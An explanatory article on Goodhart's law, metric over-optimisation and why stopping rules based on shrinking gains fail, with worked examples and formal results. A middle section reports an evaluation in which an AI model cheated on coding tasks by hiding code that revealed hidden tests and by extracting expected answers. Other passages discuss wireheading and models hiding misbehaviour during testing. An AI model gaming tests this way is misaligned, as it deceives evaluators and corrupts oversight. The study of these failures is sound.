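# Over-optimising a measured score: Goodhart's law and stopping rules based on diminishing gains

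## The tuning loop, its measured score and the goal behind it

Over-optimisation means raising a measured score past the point where the thing it stands for begins to get worse. A school can do this by drilling its pupils for one examination, and a computer program can do it by adjusting itself thousands of times an hour. Most people know the idea as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that the statistics central banks favoured kept becoming unreliable. One popular defence is to stop tuning once each further improvement in the score has become small. This defence is limited because we can infer less than one might hope about the underlying goal from a small improvement in the score.

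### How a tuning loop works

Suppose the editor of a weekly newsletter wants it to be worth her subscribers' time. She cannot observe that directly, so she measures the share of subscribers who open each issue. Every week she tries one change, such as a new style of subject line or a different sending time, and keeps it if the share goes up. This is an optimisation loop, a repeated cycle of proposing a change, measuring the result, and keeping or rejecting the change. The goal, written G, is what she wants. The measured score, or proxy, written M, is the number she tries to raise in its place. The gain is the change in M from one round to the next, so if opens go from 30 per cent to 36 and then to 39, the gains are 6 and 3 percentage points.

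A spam filter improves in much the same way, with less human labour. Its developers want it to sort the messages that users will receive next month. Since nobody has those yet, they collect a few thousand old messages that people have already labelled, and M is how well the filter sorts them. Training then adjusts the filter's internal numbers in rounds, usually by gradient descent. David Manheim describes this method in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. Each round starts from the current numbers and calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change would improve the score fastest. The method then moves to a new setting of the numbers, checks a stopping criterion, and repeats the process if the criterion isn't met.

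Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had earlier given these pieces symbols in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). In their notation, s is any possible state of the system, such as one version of the newsletter or one setting of the filter. G(s) is a number for how well that state meets the goal, and M(s) is its measured score. The person in charge knows too little about G to act on it, so she picks a threshold c and admits only the states where M(s) ≥ c. A higher c makes the selection stricter.

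Optimisation pressure is how hard someone has pushed the score. It can be measured by the number of rounds, the number of candidates tried or the distance the system has moved from where it started, but there is no agreed unit. Garrabrant once suggested counting the best of 2ⁿ random samples as n bits of optimisation, though he doubted that this resembled most real optimisation. On that scale, taking the best of 1,024 candidates is ten bits, and each doubling of the candidates adds one more. Manheim objects in the posts that the number of points visited can mislead, because a long search may only mean that the problem is hard or the search inefficient. He would look at whether the score, or the inputs behind it, have reached values that are extreme compared with most of the space. On this view, an editor who has tried two hundred nearly identical subject lines has searched a lot but applied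 rather little pressure.

The newsletter and the filter are both adaptive systems, meaning that they change themselves in response to their measured scores. Banks and universities are adaptive systems too. The people inside them know which number counts and can act on that knowledge, and the history of Goodhart's law comes from the behaviour of people like these.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

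In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the growth of the money supply. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an online repost of a first-person account by Goodhart, explains that their final objective was low inflation and that the quantity of money was an intermediate variable they hoped to manage. In the terms above, the quantity of money was M and low inflation was G.

The plan needed a stable relation between the two, and Goodhart had estimated part of one himself. As an economist at the Bank of England, he worked on a demand-for-money function, a formula that predicts how much money people and firms will want to hold, given their incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the 1970 results looked quite stable. The Bank used them to argue for scrapping its direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates alone appeared to be enough. A new regime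 followed in 1971, and banks then competed so fiercely for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it. The Bank had chosen broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, as its main measure, and in 1972 and 1973 it grew far faster than the formula predicted. The formula for narrow money, to which the Bank had given less weight, continued to work.

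Goodhart noticed that something similar had happened in most developed countries. The relation that broke down worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he wrote in what he called a "jocular footnote" that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". These regularities are real rather than coincidental, but they depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected (Steele, 1999, *What is Goodhart's Law?*), and the reform of 1971 changed those institutions.

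Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, arguably stated the idea first. In his version, usually cited from a 1976 paper, the more weight an indicator carries in government decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it should monitor. *Campbell's Law* repeats his example of a police force that officials judge by the proportion of crimes it solves. Officers fail to record complaints, or delay recording them until they have solved the case. They also press suspects to confess to crimes they did not commit in exchange for a plea bargain, because each confession counts as a crime solved.

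The best-known wording came last, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was writing about the auditing of British universities, and complained that audit "does more than monitor". One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree. The more students and employers expect everyone to get one, the less it shows about any particular student.

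Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern are quoted interchangeably, but their claims are slightly different. Goodhart says that a statistical relation between two quantities weakens when somebody tries to use it for control. Campbell writes about people who have a reason to tamper with the number, and is the only one of the three to claim that the activity it tracks also suffers. Strathern says only that the number stops being informative, without mentioning statistics or motives.

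The Thatcher government later largely achieved its goal of lower inflation, even though broad money, the measure at the centre of its financial strategy, had become misleading. When the government lifted a control on bank deposits in 1980, broad money jumped by nearly 5 per cent in a single month, and it kept growing fast for years. Goodhart reports that incomes did not surge with it and that inflation fell at about the rate the government had wanted. Output did fall sharply for a while. Anyone guided by broad money in those years would have concluded that policy was far too loose.

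### What can happen when tuning goes on

Manheim and Garrabrant describe their subject as using a metric so much that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", and they trace this to four mechanisms. The difference between ineffective and harmful matters a good deal to anyone deciding when to stop. The table below uses the newsletter example again, with invented numbers. Opens are a percentage, and the last three columns show three possible histories of the goal, which the editor cannot see, on a scale from 0 to 100.

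| Week | Opens (M) | Gain in M | G keeps rising | G levels off | G rises, then falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | – | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 36 | 6 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 2 | 39 | 3 | 59 | 58 | 58 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 1.5 | 61 | 58 | 55 |
| 4 | 41 | 0.5 | 62 | 58 | 51 |

In the first history, clearer subject lines keep helping subscribers find what they want. In the second, the later improvements attract people who glance at the issue and close it, which neither helps nor harms them. In the third, the subject lines from week 3 onward promise more than the issue contains, and subscribers who feel cheated read less of it.

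Only the third history is over-optimisation. The goal peaks in week 2, then loses nearly all its gains over the next two weeks as opens keep rising. In the second history, the editor wastes her time but the newsletter gets no worse. That history would still count as a failure under Strathern's wording, because by week 4 the measure no longer indicates anything about quality.

### Two reasons to halt

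The editor might stop because another week of trials would take more effort than a half-point gain in the open rate is worth, or because she suspects she is making the newsletter worse. Either reason would end the same tuning loop, but a single stopping rule may not cover both.

A rule for saving effort needs only the score and a rough idea of how much effort a round takes. In the simplest version, she picks a gain threshold, ε, and stops when a round's gain is no larger than ε. More cautious versions wait for several small gains in a row. With ε set at 1 point, the loop in the table stops after week 4. If the first history was the true one, this may be a false stop, meaning that she stopped while worthwhile improvement was still possible. If she sets ε too low, she spends a few extra weeks for little improvement. Both mistakes are tolerable, and she can usually fix a false stop by restarting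 the loop.

A rule for avoiding harm needs information about whether G is rising or falling. The opens and the gains in the table are the same for all three histories, so any rule she bases on those two columns stops the loop in the same week whichever history is true. In the third history, that is two weeks late. Changing ε does not fix this, because although a threshold of 3 would stop the loop at the peak, she could choose it only by knowing where the peak was. In the first history, the same threshold would lose three points of real improvement.

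Nor do gains have to shrink before the goal turns. Suppose that in week 3 the editor tries the subject line "There is a problem with your account". Opens might leap by ten points, the largest gain of the whole exercise, and a rule that waits for small gains would let her carry on. Broad money in 1972 and 1973 also parted from its old relation by growing too fast. (The parallel is loose, since the Bank was trying to steer that number and had no wish to maximise it.)

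The two reasons can still coincide. Stopping when gains become small will protect the newsletter fairly well if honest improvements to subject lines run out at about the time dishonest ones begin to raise M, and if the dishonest ones raise M only a little. But this depends on how this particular M relates to this particular G, which someone has to establish separately because it can't be inferred from the gains alone.

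Programmers do sometimes halt training for the second reason. In the discussion under Manheim's post, one reader asks about early stopping, the practice of ending training before the score has gone as high as it can. The reader guesses that it works because a long optimisation is liable to end on a "tall and narrow peak" that does not carry over to new cases. If so, early stopping helps by limiting how hard the score is optimised, and the size of the last gain matters little.

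### Selection and control

The harm from stopping late depends on whether the process can return to an earlier point. Manheim's posts use a distinction that Abram Demski, another writer on the Alignment Forum, drew between selection and control. A selection process generates candidates, scores them and outputs one. The rejected candidates have no effect on the world. A control process steers a system that is already running. It follows a single path, and each step has consequences and changes what is possible afterwards.

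Building and flying a rocket involves both selection and control. Engineers who simulate a thousand designs and build the best one are selecting. The guidance system that keeps the rocket on course is controlling, because it cannot fly the first minute again to try another angle. Gradient descent falls somewhere between the two because it moves through the space of settings step by step, although Manheim counts almost all its actual uses as selection.

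In a selection loop, an over-optimised candidate does no harm until somebody uses it, and engineers who have saved earlier versions can return to one. They need some way other than M to tell which version was better, because the latest will always score highest on M. In a control loop, stopping leaves the system in whatever state it has reached. The Bank of England could not rerun 1972 with the old lending limits in place. The newsletter has features of both, since the editor can restore last month's subject lines in a minute, but subscribers who have stopped trusting her may not come back.

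Selection can also fail when the tests miss a fault. In one of Manheim's examples, designers keep cutting a rocket's weight to save money. The rocket performs well in every trial but has a structural weakness that shows only in conditions nobody tested. Some failures need hardly any optimisation. Manheim imagines someone who moves a cup right up against a wall to catch more water and breaks it with that single move, before there has been any run of gains to watch.

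## Four ways a score comes apart from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant call their four mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. A basketball coach who recruits players by height could encounter any of them. Her goal, G, is a team that plays well, and her measured score, M, is the players' height. Height is a sensible score to start with because tall people tend to be better at basketball.

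### Regressional: the score includes noise

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, uses this coach to illustrate the regressional variant. When she picks the tallest applicants, she selects partly for ability and partly for height unrelated to ability. If she expects the general trend between height and ability to hold fully for these players, they will on average disappoint her.

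In the simplest model, M = G + X, where X is noise, meaning anything that affects the score but is unrelated to the goal. Suppose G and X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. If a candidate scores 3, the coach knows only that G and X add up to 3. Because G and X are independent and have the same distribution, their expected values given this score are equal, so each is 1.5.

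In general, the expected goal value is M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)), which is half the score when the variances are equal. If the noise had four times the variance of the goal, the expected goal value for a score of 3 would be only 0.6.

Anyone who reads the 3 as an estimate of the goal will be 1.5 too optimistic on average. The shortfall grows as selection gets stricter, to 2 points at a score of 4 and 3 points at a score of 6. But the expected goal value also grows, to 2 and then to 3, so the candidate with the higher score is still the better choice. Harder selection does no harm here. (This depends on the normal distribution, and can fail if very large errors are common enough.)

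The coach can remove the disappointment by correcting the scores. *Embedded Agency* recommends a Bayes estimate, which replaces each raw score with the expected goal value given that score. In the model above, she would halve every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Sometimes the correction also improves the choice. Suppose that G again has variance 1, but the noise is either +10 or −10, with equal probability. A score of 11 then almost certainly means a goal value of 1, and a score of −8 almost certainly means a goal value of 2, so the candidate with the lower score is better. However, the calculation is often too hard to carry out, and it is only trustworthy if its assumptions describe the real world well enough.

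The coach can't tell from her gains how much of the score is noise, although in the equal-variance model she doesn't need to know that to avoid harm. In that model, the best of 10 candidates has an expected score of about 2.2, the best of 100 about 3.5 and the best of 1,000 about 4.6. The expected goal values are half of these. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates brings a smaller gain, but only because exceptional candidates are rare. The gains would be the same if the score contained no noise and the goal had a variance of 2.

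### Extremal: the relation changes at high scores

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the score into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. A coach who extrapolated the link between height and skill from players of ordinary basketball heights would have expected Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, to be a champion, but Wadlow needed leg braces to walk.

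Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In one, which they call model insufficiency, the true relation between score and goal is the same everywhere, but people have approximated it with something too simple. Suppose the goal is G = M − M²/20, where M is the score. For scores between 0 and 2, the line 0.9 × M matches this to within 0.05, and few people would look for anything more complicated. At a score of 10, the line predicts 9, but the true value is 5, the highest it ever gets. At a score of 20, the line predicts 18 and the true value is zero.

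The other way is a change in regime, where different causes operate in different ranges. Wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. An instrument can also create a change of this kind. If a wind gauge reads too low beyond the speeds it was built for, a reading near its maximum will go with more damage than the lower readings would suggest. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the goal G equals M + x up to some boundary a, and M + y above it. If x and y are constants and y is lower, the goal drops once at the boundary and then rises again, so an extremal failure need not be a long decline.

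*Embedded Agency* describes this variant as especially frightening, because the change often comes with "little or no warning". Weak optimisation may stay inside the familiar range, so nobody sees the relation fail. Gains in the score don't reliably show when the loop leaves that range, because they need not change at the boundary. In the curved example, a loop that adds one point to M every round gains 1 in round 9, just before the goal peaks, and 1 in round 11, just after it has begun to fall. It would be more useful to compare the current score, and the inputs that produced it, with the range in which somebody checked the relation.

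### Causal: the intervention bypasses the goal

Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes to raise the score in a way that bypasses whatever produces the goal. Suppose the coach gives everyone shoes with very thick soles. Measured height goes up, but the team plays no better, or plays worse if people start turning their ankles. Choosing tall players would have worked, because the tall players available to her were naturally tall.

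Suppose a doctor wants to cure an infection, and the measured score is how close the patient's thermometer reading is to normal. The infection raises the patient's temperature, which raises the reading. Manheim and Garrabrant would call giving the patient paracetamol an intermediary intervention, since it lowers the temperature but leaves the bacteria alone. The reading is then a much less reliable sign of the infection. Cooling the thermometer itself would be metric manipulation, as when a teacher raises learning scores by altering the grades.

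Their remaining case is an intervention on a shared cause. Pupils' results on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests in general. A teacher who trains everyone in that skill may well raise both results. But if all the pupils now have it, the remaining correlation comes from other factors and is probably weaker, so one result predicts the other less well. More of this training may achieve less, and could be counterproductive.

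This can happen even to someone who correctly understood how the system worked beforehand. A developer with a perfect model of wind speeds could use it to choose sites for windmills, and then find that building many windmills had slowed the wind. *Embedded Agency* focuses more on mistaken beliefs, and gives the example of someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain.

If the intervention has no effect on the goal, further tuning raises M without changing G. If the intervention also does damage, G falls. The size of the gains mostly reflects how easy the score is to move. For a patient with a bacterial infection, paracetamol might produce a large gain within an hour, whereas antibiotics might produce small gains over several days. A doctor who judged the two treatments by their gains would choose paracetamol, which doesn't cure the infection. She would learn far more by testing for the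 bacteria.

### Adversarial: another agent exploits the score

In adversarial Goodhart, the relation between M and G breaks down because another agent, with its own goals, responds to the choice of score. For example, players who know that the coach wants height can exaggerate theirs. This variant differs from the others because the choice of score causes the agent's behaviour. The players had no reason to lie about their height before the coach began to recruit by it.

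An agent can sometimes exploit a score without falsifying anything. Manheim and Garrabrant model a regulator whose score is the regulator's goal plus noise, and an agent who selects states where the noise and the agent's own goal are both high. When the regulator then picks the states with the highest scores, many score high because of the noise, and those are the states the agent wanted. An online seller could do this by setting the highest margins on products whose star ratings happen to be higher than the products deserve, knowing that shoppers sort by rating.

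Incentives can make the original problem worse. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. Dead cobras, M, kept arriving, and the office that paid the rewards might have thought the scheme was working very well, but the country ended up with more live cobras than before.

An evaluation by METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, gives an idea of how far exploitation can move a score. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

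The model cheated on some of the tasks, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same basic software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

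| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle interval is very wide. METR instead used other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model's abilities were not far beyond the state of the art. METR also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

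METR was measuring the model, not tuning it, so these figures do not show a goal falling as a score rose. Even so, the same set of runs can support estimates more than twenty times apart. A developer who tuned successive models against the uncorrected score could have mistaken the exploits for a large gain in ability, and a rule that stops tuning when gains become small would not have been triggered.

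*Embedded Agency* points out that an adversary may also have reason to behave well during testing, in which case the early gains are real and the problems appear later. METR has a related worry that if future models show much less of this behaviour, they may have learned to hide it.

### Goal features missing from the score

A score can be accurate about everything it covers and still leave out part of the goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and G is the sum of the four. The paper models the limits on users' attention and page space by requiring the squares of the four values to sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers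 include only revenue and engagement in M.

The table applies these formulas to an invented starting point. Each step moves the same distance along the limit in the direction that raises M fastest, except the last, which is shorter because M reaches its maximum.

| Step | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | M | Gain in M | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | – | 16.0 |
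| 1 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 3.7 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 1.4 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 14.1 |

At first the site has far more diversity than revenue, so giving up a little diversity adds a lot of revenue. After step 2 the trade is a bad one. The gains do shrink in this case, but too late to be much use. When the goal peaks, the gain is still 3.7, not far below the first gain of 4.3. A gain threshold of 1 would let the loop run to step 5, by which time the site is worse than when it started.

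Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that something like this happens very generally. They assume that the goal increases with every attribute and that a resource limit eventually forces trade-offs between attributes. They also assume that the score M omits at least one attribute and increases with each one it includes, and that the optimiser continues until M approaches the highest value it can reach. If the process then settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could still raise M by shifting resources from an omitted attribute to an included one.

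The minimum might be tolerable, but their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is disastrous. The crucial condition is that, for any level of G, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are enough to guarantee this, given some further technical assumptions. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete score will eventually push G below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table, diversity and well-being cannot go below zero, which limits the damage.

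The theorem describes the eventual outcome under any optimisation method. It doesn't predict when the peak will occur, and it isn't an argument against a loop that stops at step 2. Other results on imperfect scores need similarly careful reading. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any error in specifying a goal, however small, leaves room for a catastrophic proxy. But it adds that the proxy in the proof is not particularly natural, and that when the conditions on a proxy are strict, the most natural ones should be well aligned. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the error looks quite natural. The score matches the true reward except that it adds a small reward, a twentieth of the final one, for reaching an intermediate step. Collecting the final reward commits the system to a long wait afterwards, so it gets the highest average score by staying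 at the intermediate step permanently.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask whether changing the score along the way helps. They let the designer look at the state of the world at regular intervals, and then keep the score, replace it or switch the optimiser off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the optimiser might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in M, so the only safe choice is never to switch it on. They get a better result by assuming that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only to increase the ones in the score.

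The designer then needs to know the sensitivity of each attribute, which is how much G rises when the attribute gets a little more of the limited resource. If M consists of the most sensitive attributes, any increase in M close to the current state also increases G. The designer can keep reselecting the attributes in this way, as long as the optimiser moves slowly enough between checks. The guarantee ends when the most sensitive attribute outside M is as sensitive as those in it. In the table this happens at step 2, where all four attributes are equally sensitive. Updating the score therefore protects the goal here, but the designer has to know each attribute's current sensitivity and cannot learn it from the gains in M.

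### Are four categories enough?

Manheim and Garrabrant list "(at least) four" mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* raises a possible fifth, wireheading, in which a system that learns from a reward signal takes control of the signal. Wireheading could be classed as extremal, because such outcomes lie far outside the typical range, or as causal, because controlling the signal breaks its link to the goal. The paper leaves its classification open.

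Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, claims to have a complete list of the errors that make a score diverge from its goal. Anyone who intervenes in a system relies on beliefs about its causes, and can be wrong about which things affect which (structure), the strength or shape of those effects (function), or the role of chance (randomness). In this typology, causal Goodhart is an error of structure and extremal Goodhart is a kind of functional error. Regressional Goodhart is an extra path that runs from the intervention to the measurement and bypasses the goal. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the world has changed since the person learned how it worked.

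This account treats every Goodhart problem as a misunderstanding, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant think the windmill problem can arise without one. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Mateusz counts something as a failure only if the result falls short of expectations and the person would, in hindsight, have acted differently. By that definition, a developer who foresaw the slower wind and built the windmills anyway has not failed, even though wind speed no longer behaves as it did.

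The categories also overlap. Three describe relations between variables, while the adversarial one describes who is responsible. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that an adversary can work through any of the other three. For example, a cobra breeder manipulates the metric, which would count as causal Goodhart if the authorities did it. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) uses the term "causal Goodhart" for cases where agents who know how they will be scored change their behaviour, which seems to fit the adversarial category at least as well.

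Regressional Goodhart's place on the list is also debatable. Under Strathern's wording, the score must stop being a good measure, but in the coach's model it never does, because each extra point of M is worth half a point of G at every level. Manheim and Garrabrant nevertheless consider regressional Goodhart the most fundamental effect, because no imperfect score can avoid it.

*Building less-flawed metrics* sorts the failures by their practical causes instead. One cause is that people measure whatever is easy to collect. For example, the physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed the h-index, a measure of a scientist's contributions, largely because a citation database made it simple to compute. Another is that people may be confused about their goal, or have a goal that makes no sense. Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme has no category for this, because they assume that G has a definite value in every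 state.

Someone deciding whether to continue a tuning loop can best use the taxonomy as a list of things to check. *Embedded Agency* suggests that the variants appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger, first regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If so, a loop that has run smoothly so far may only have reached the milder ones. But identifying the variant is not enough to tell whether the goal is falling, because training pupils in test-taking can raise both the score and the goal for a while, and so can tuning towards an extreme. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits the taxonomy with separating the cases "while not fully formalising the problem", and proposes classifying Goodhart effects by strength, which is closer to what someone running the loop needs to know.

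## How the size of rare errors decides whether pushing harder hurts

In the coach's normal-distribution model, stricter selection never hurt, because very large errors were extremely rare. But if a few candidates get enormous scores by accident, a strict enough selection will pick mostly those candidates.

Statisticians describe how common extreme values are by a distribution's tail, the probability that a quantity exceeds some high value. Adult height has a light tail, and nobody on record has been twice the average, whereas wealth has a heavy tail, and some people own many thousands of times the average. If the heights of two strangers add up to four metres, both are probably about two metres tall. If their wealth adds up to a billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

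*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, meaning that the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), grows without limit for every positive t. The normal and exponential distributions are therefore light-tailed, while a power law, such as one where the probability of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x³, is heavy-tailed.

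### Raising the bar

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the coach's model, M = G + X, but let the error X follow various distributions. They keep only the candidates whose score reaches a bar, then raise the bar without limit and follow the correlation between M and G among the survivors. If it approaches zero, they call this a weak Goodhart's law, meaning roughly that further optimisation is useless. If it turns negative, the law is strong and further optimisation does harm. (*Take Goodhart Seriously*, from 2025, uses the same regimes in its case for a limit set in advance.)

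Suppose goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a candidate picked at random has an expected value of 0.5. The table compares two errors, both independent of the goal. One is exponential with a mean of 0.1, so it exceeds x with probability e^(−10x). The other follows a power law that starts at 0.1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 0.001/x³. The power-law error has the smaller standard deviation, 0.087 against 0.1.

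| Bar on M | Share passing, exponential error | Expected goal, exponential error | Share passing, power-law error | Expected goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.69 | 65% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.90 | 15% | 0.91 |
| 1.1 | 3.7% | 0.90 | 5.0% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.067% | 0.90 | 0.18% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.00045% | 0.90 | 0.038% | 0.67 |
| 5 | almost none | 0.90 | 0.0011% | 0.56 |

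Up to a bar of 1.1, the two errors give almost the same results, with the power law slightly better at the end of that range. From there, the goal stays at 0.90 under the exponential error but loses most of its improvement under the power law. Its power-law value is c/(2c − 1), where c is the bar, which approaches 0.5, the value with no selection, as c increases.

The reason is how much more likely a perfect candidate, with a goal value of 1, is to pass than a worthless one, with a goal value of 0. At a bar of 2, the perfect candidate needs an error of at least 1 and the worthless one needs at least 2. Under the exponential error, the perfect candidate is about 22,000 times as likely to pass at every bar from 1 upwards, so raising the bar further doesn't change the mix of survivors. Under the power law, the ratio is 8 at a bar of 2, about 2 at a bar of 5, and approaches 1 as the bar rises,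 because one point of real merit hardly matters when passing depends mainly on a large error. With a normal error, the ratio would grow without limit and the expected goal value would approach 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in the exponential case, the correlation between goal and score among survivors is exactly zero once the bar is high enough, which they class as a weak Goodhart's law. With a power-law error, the correlation turns negative because worse candidates overshoot the bar by more. At a bar of 2 in the example, survivors with a goal value of 0 have an average score of 3, while those with a goal value of 1 average only 2.5. When goal and error are both normal, the correlation fades very slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a quarter of the goal's, the score remains a reasonable guide until selection is stricter than about one in 3,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang class this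 case as weak too, although the goal keeps rising.

A heavy-tailed error is less of a problem if the goal has an even heavier tail. In that case, if both follow power laws, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers approaches 1 as selection gets stricter, so the score becomes a better guide.

### What the gains look like

Suppose that each round of a loop makes selection ten times stricter. The gain is how much the bar rises from one round to the next.

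| Share kept | Gain, exponential error | Expected goal, exponential error | Gain, power-law error | Expected goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0.90 | – | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| 0.1% | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 0.01% | 0.23 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 0.61 |

With an exponential error, the score gains the same amount every round, but the goal doesn't improve. With a power-law error, the gains grow as the goal falls. A gain threshold of 0.2 would happen to halt the power-law loop at 1 per cent, not far past the peak, but would never halt the exponential one. A threshold of 0.15 would halt neither. With a normal error, as in the coach's model, the gains would shrink while the goal was still improving, so halting could be a false stop.

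A loop that tests candidates one at a time reveals even less about the size of rare errors. If the candidates' scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the nth has a 1/n chance of beating all the earlier ones, whatever the distribution. A rule that only counted rounds without a new best score would therefore behave the same way under all these errors.

### Worse than no selection at all

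Selection can leave the surviving candidates worse than average only if the error depends on the goal. If the error is independent, a candidate with a higher goal value needs a smaller error to reach the bar, so it is at least as likely to pass. Harder selection can then undo the earlier improvement but can't push the goal below its starting average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang still count the power-law case as strong Goodhart, because the goal falls from its peak.

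In one constructed example, this fall has no limit. The goal ranges from 0 downwards, and the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. But the error has a slightly thicker tail for worse candidates, so enormous errors are more common among them, and raising the score required for selection picks worse and worse candidates. Checking the mean and variance of the error at every level of the goal would not reveal the problem.

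A small simulation in the same paper suggests how a dependence might arise in practice. A recommendation algorithm is designed to learn a user's taste, but the taste drifts towards whatever the algorithm has already shown, and the score underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, score and goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest score had a goal value of 986, while the highest goal value of any version was 56,539.

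Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. In one of their models, large errors tend to accompany small goal values, and raising the bar drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error's tail is lighter, because an error of a given size then implies an even smaller goal value. They use "strong" to mean that the goal goes to its minimum, "weak" to mean that it stays below its maximum, and "benign" to mean that the correlation fades but the goal still reaches its maximum. The power-law example above is therefore strong in the 2024 paper's terms but weak in theirs.

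They find that when the goal and the error are jointly normal, pushing the score higher does no harm, even if the two are correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error. If the error varies more, light tails can still fail to prevent harm. For example, if the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the goal by a quarter of a point on average. The goal would start falling in the first round, so a modest trial should reveal the problem.

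Kwa and colleagues give a subtler example in which the goal value is normally distributed with variance 1. The error is zero for very good and very bad candidates, and normal with variance 4 for ordinary ones, whose goal values lie between −1 and 1. Among candidates that clear a high bar, ordinary ones with lucky errors outnumber the excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected goal value as 0, but the distributions they state lead to 1, because a higher goal value still helps an ordinary candidate clear the bar. In either case, the expected goal value approaches a finite limit even as the score grows without bound.

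### High scores at a small KL divergence

Developers of language models often apply pressure differently, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model, trained to predict people's preferences, scores a language model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. To keep the tuned model close to the original, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which is the sum, over all outputs, of P × log(P/Q), where P is an output's probability under the tuned model and Q is its probability under the original. They hope that a model that stays close to the original will keep producing outputs that the reward model scores accurately.

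Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence from the original model guarantees very little if that model's scores are heavy-tailed. A tuned model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, by behaving almost exactly like the original but very occasionally producing an output with an extremely high score.

Suppose the original model's scores follow the power law from the tables. If a tuned model scores above 1,000 on one in 100 of its outputs, its average score rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of 0.22. If it instead scores above 100,000 on one in 10,000 outputs, the average still rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.003. If the original scores were exponential, either change would require a KL divergence of about 100, because the original model would almost never produce such outputs.

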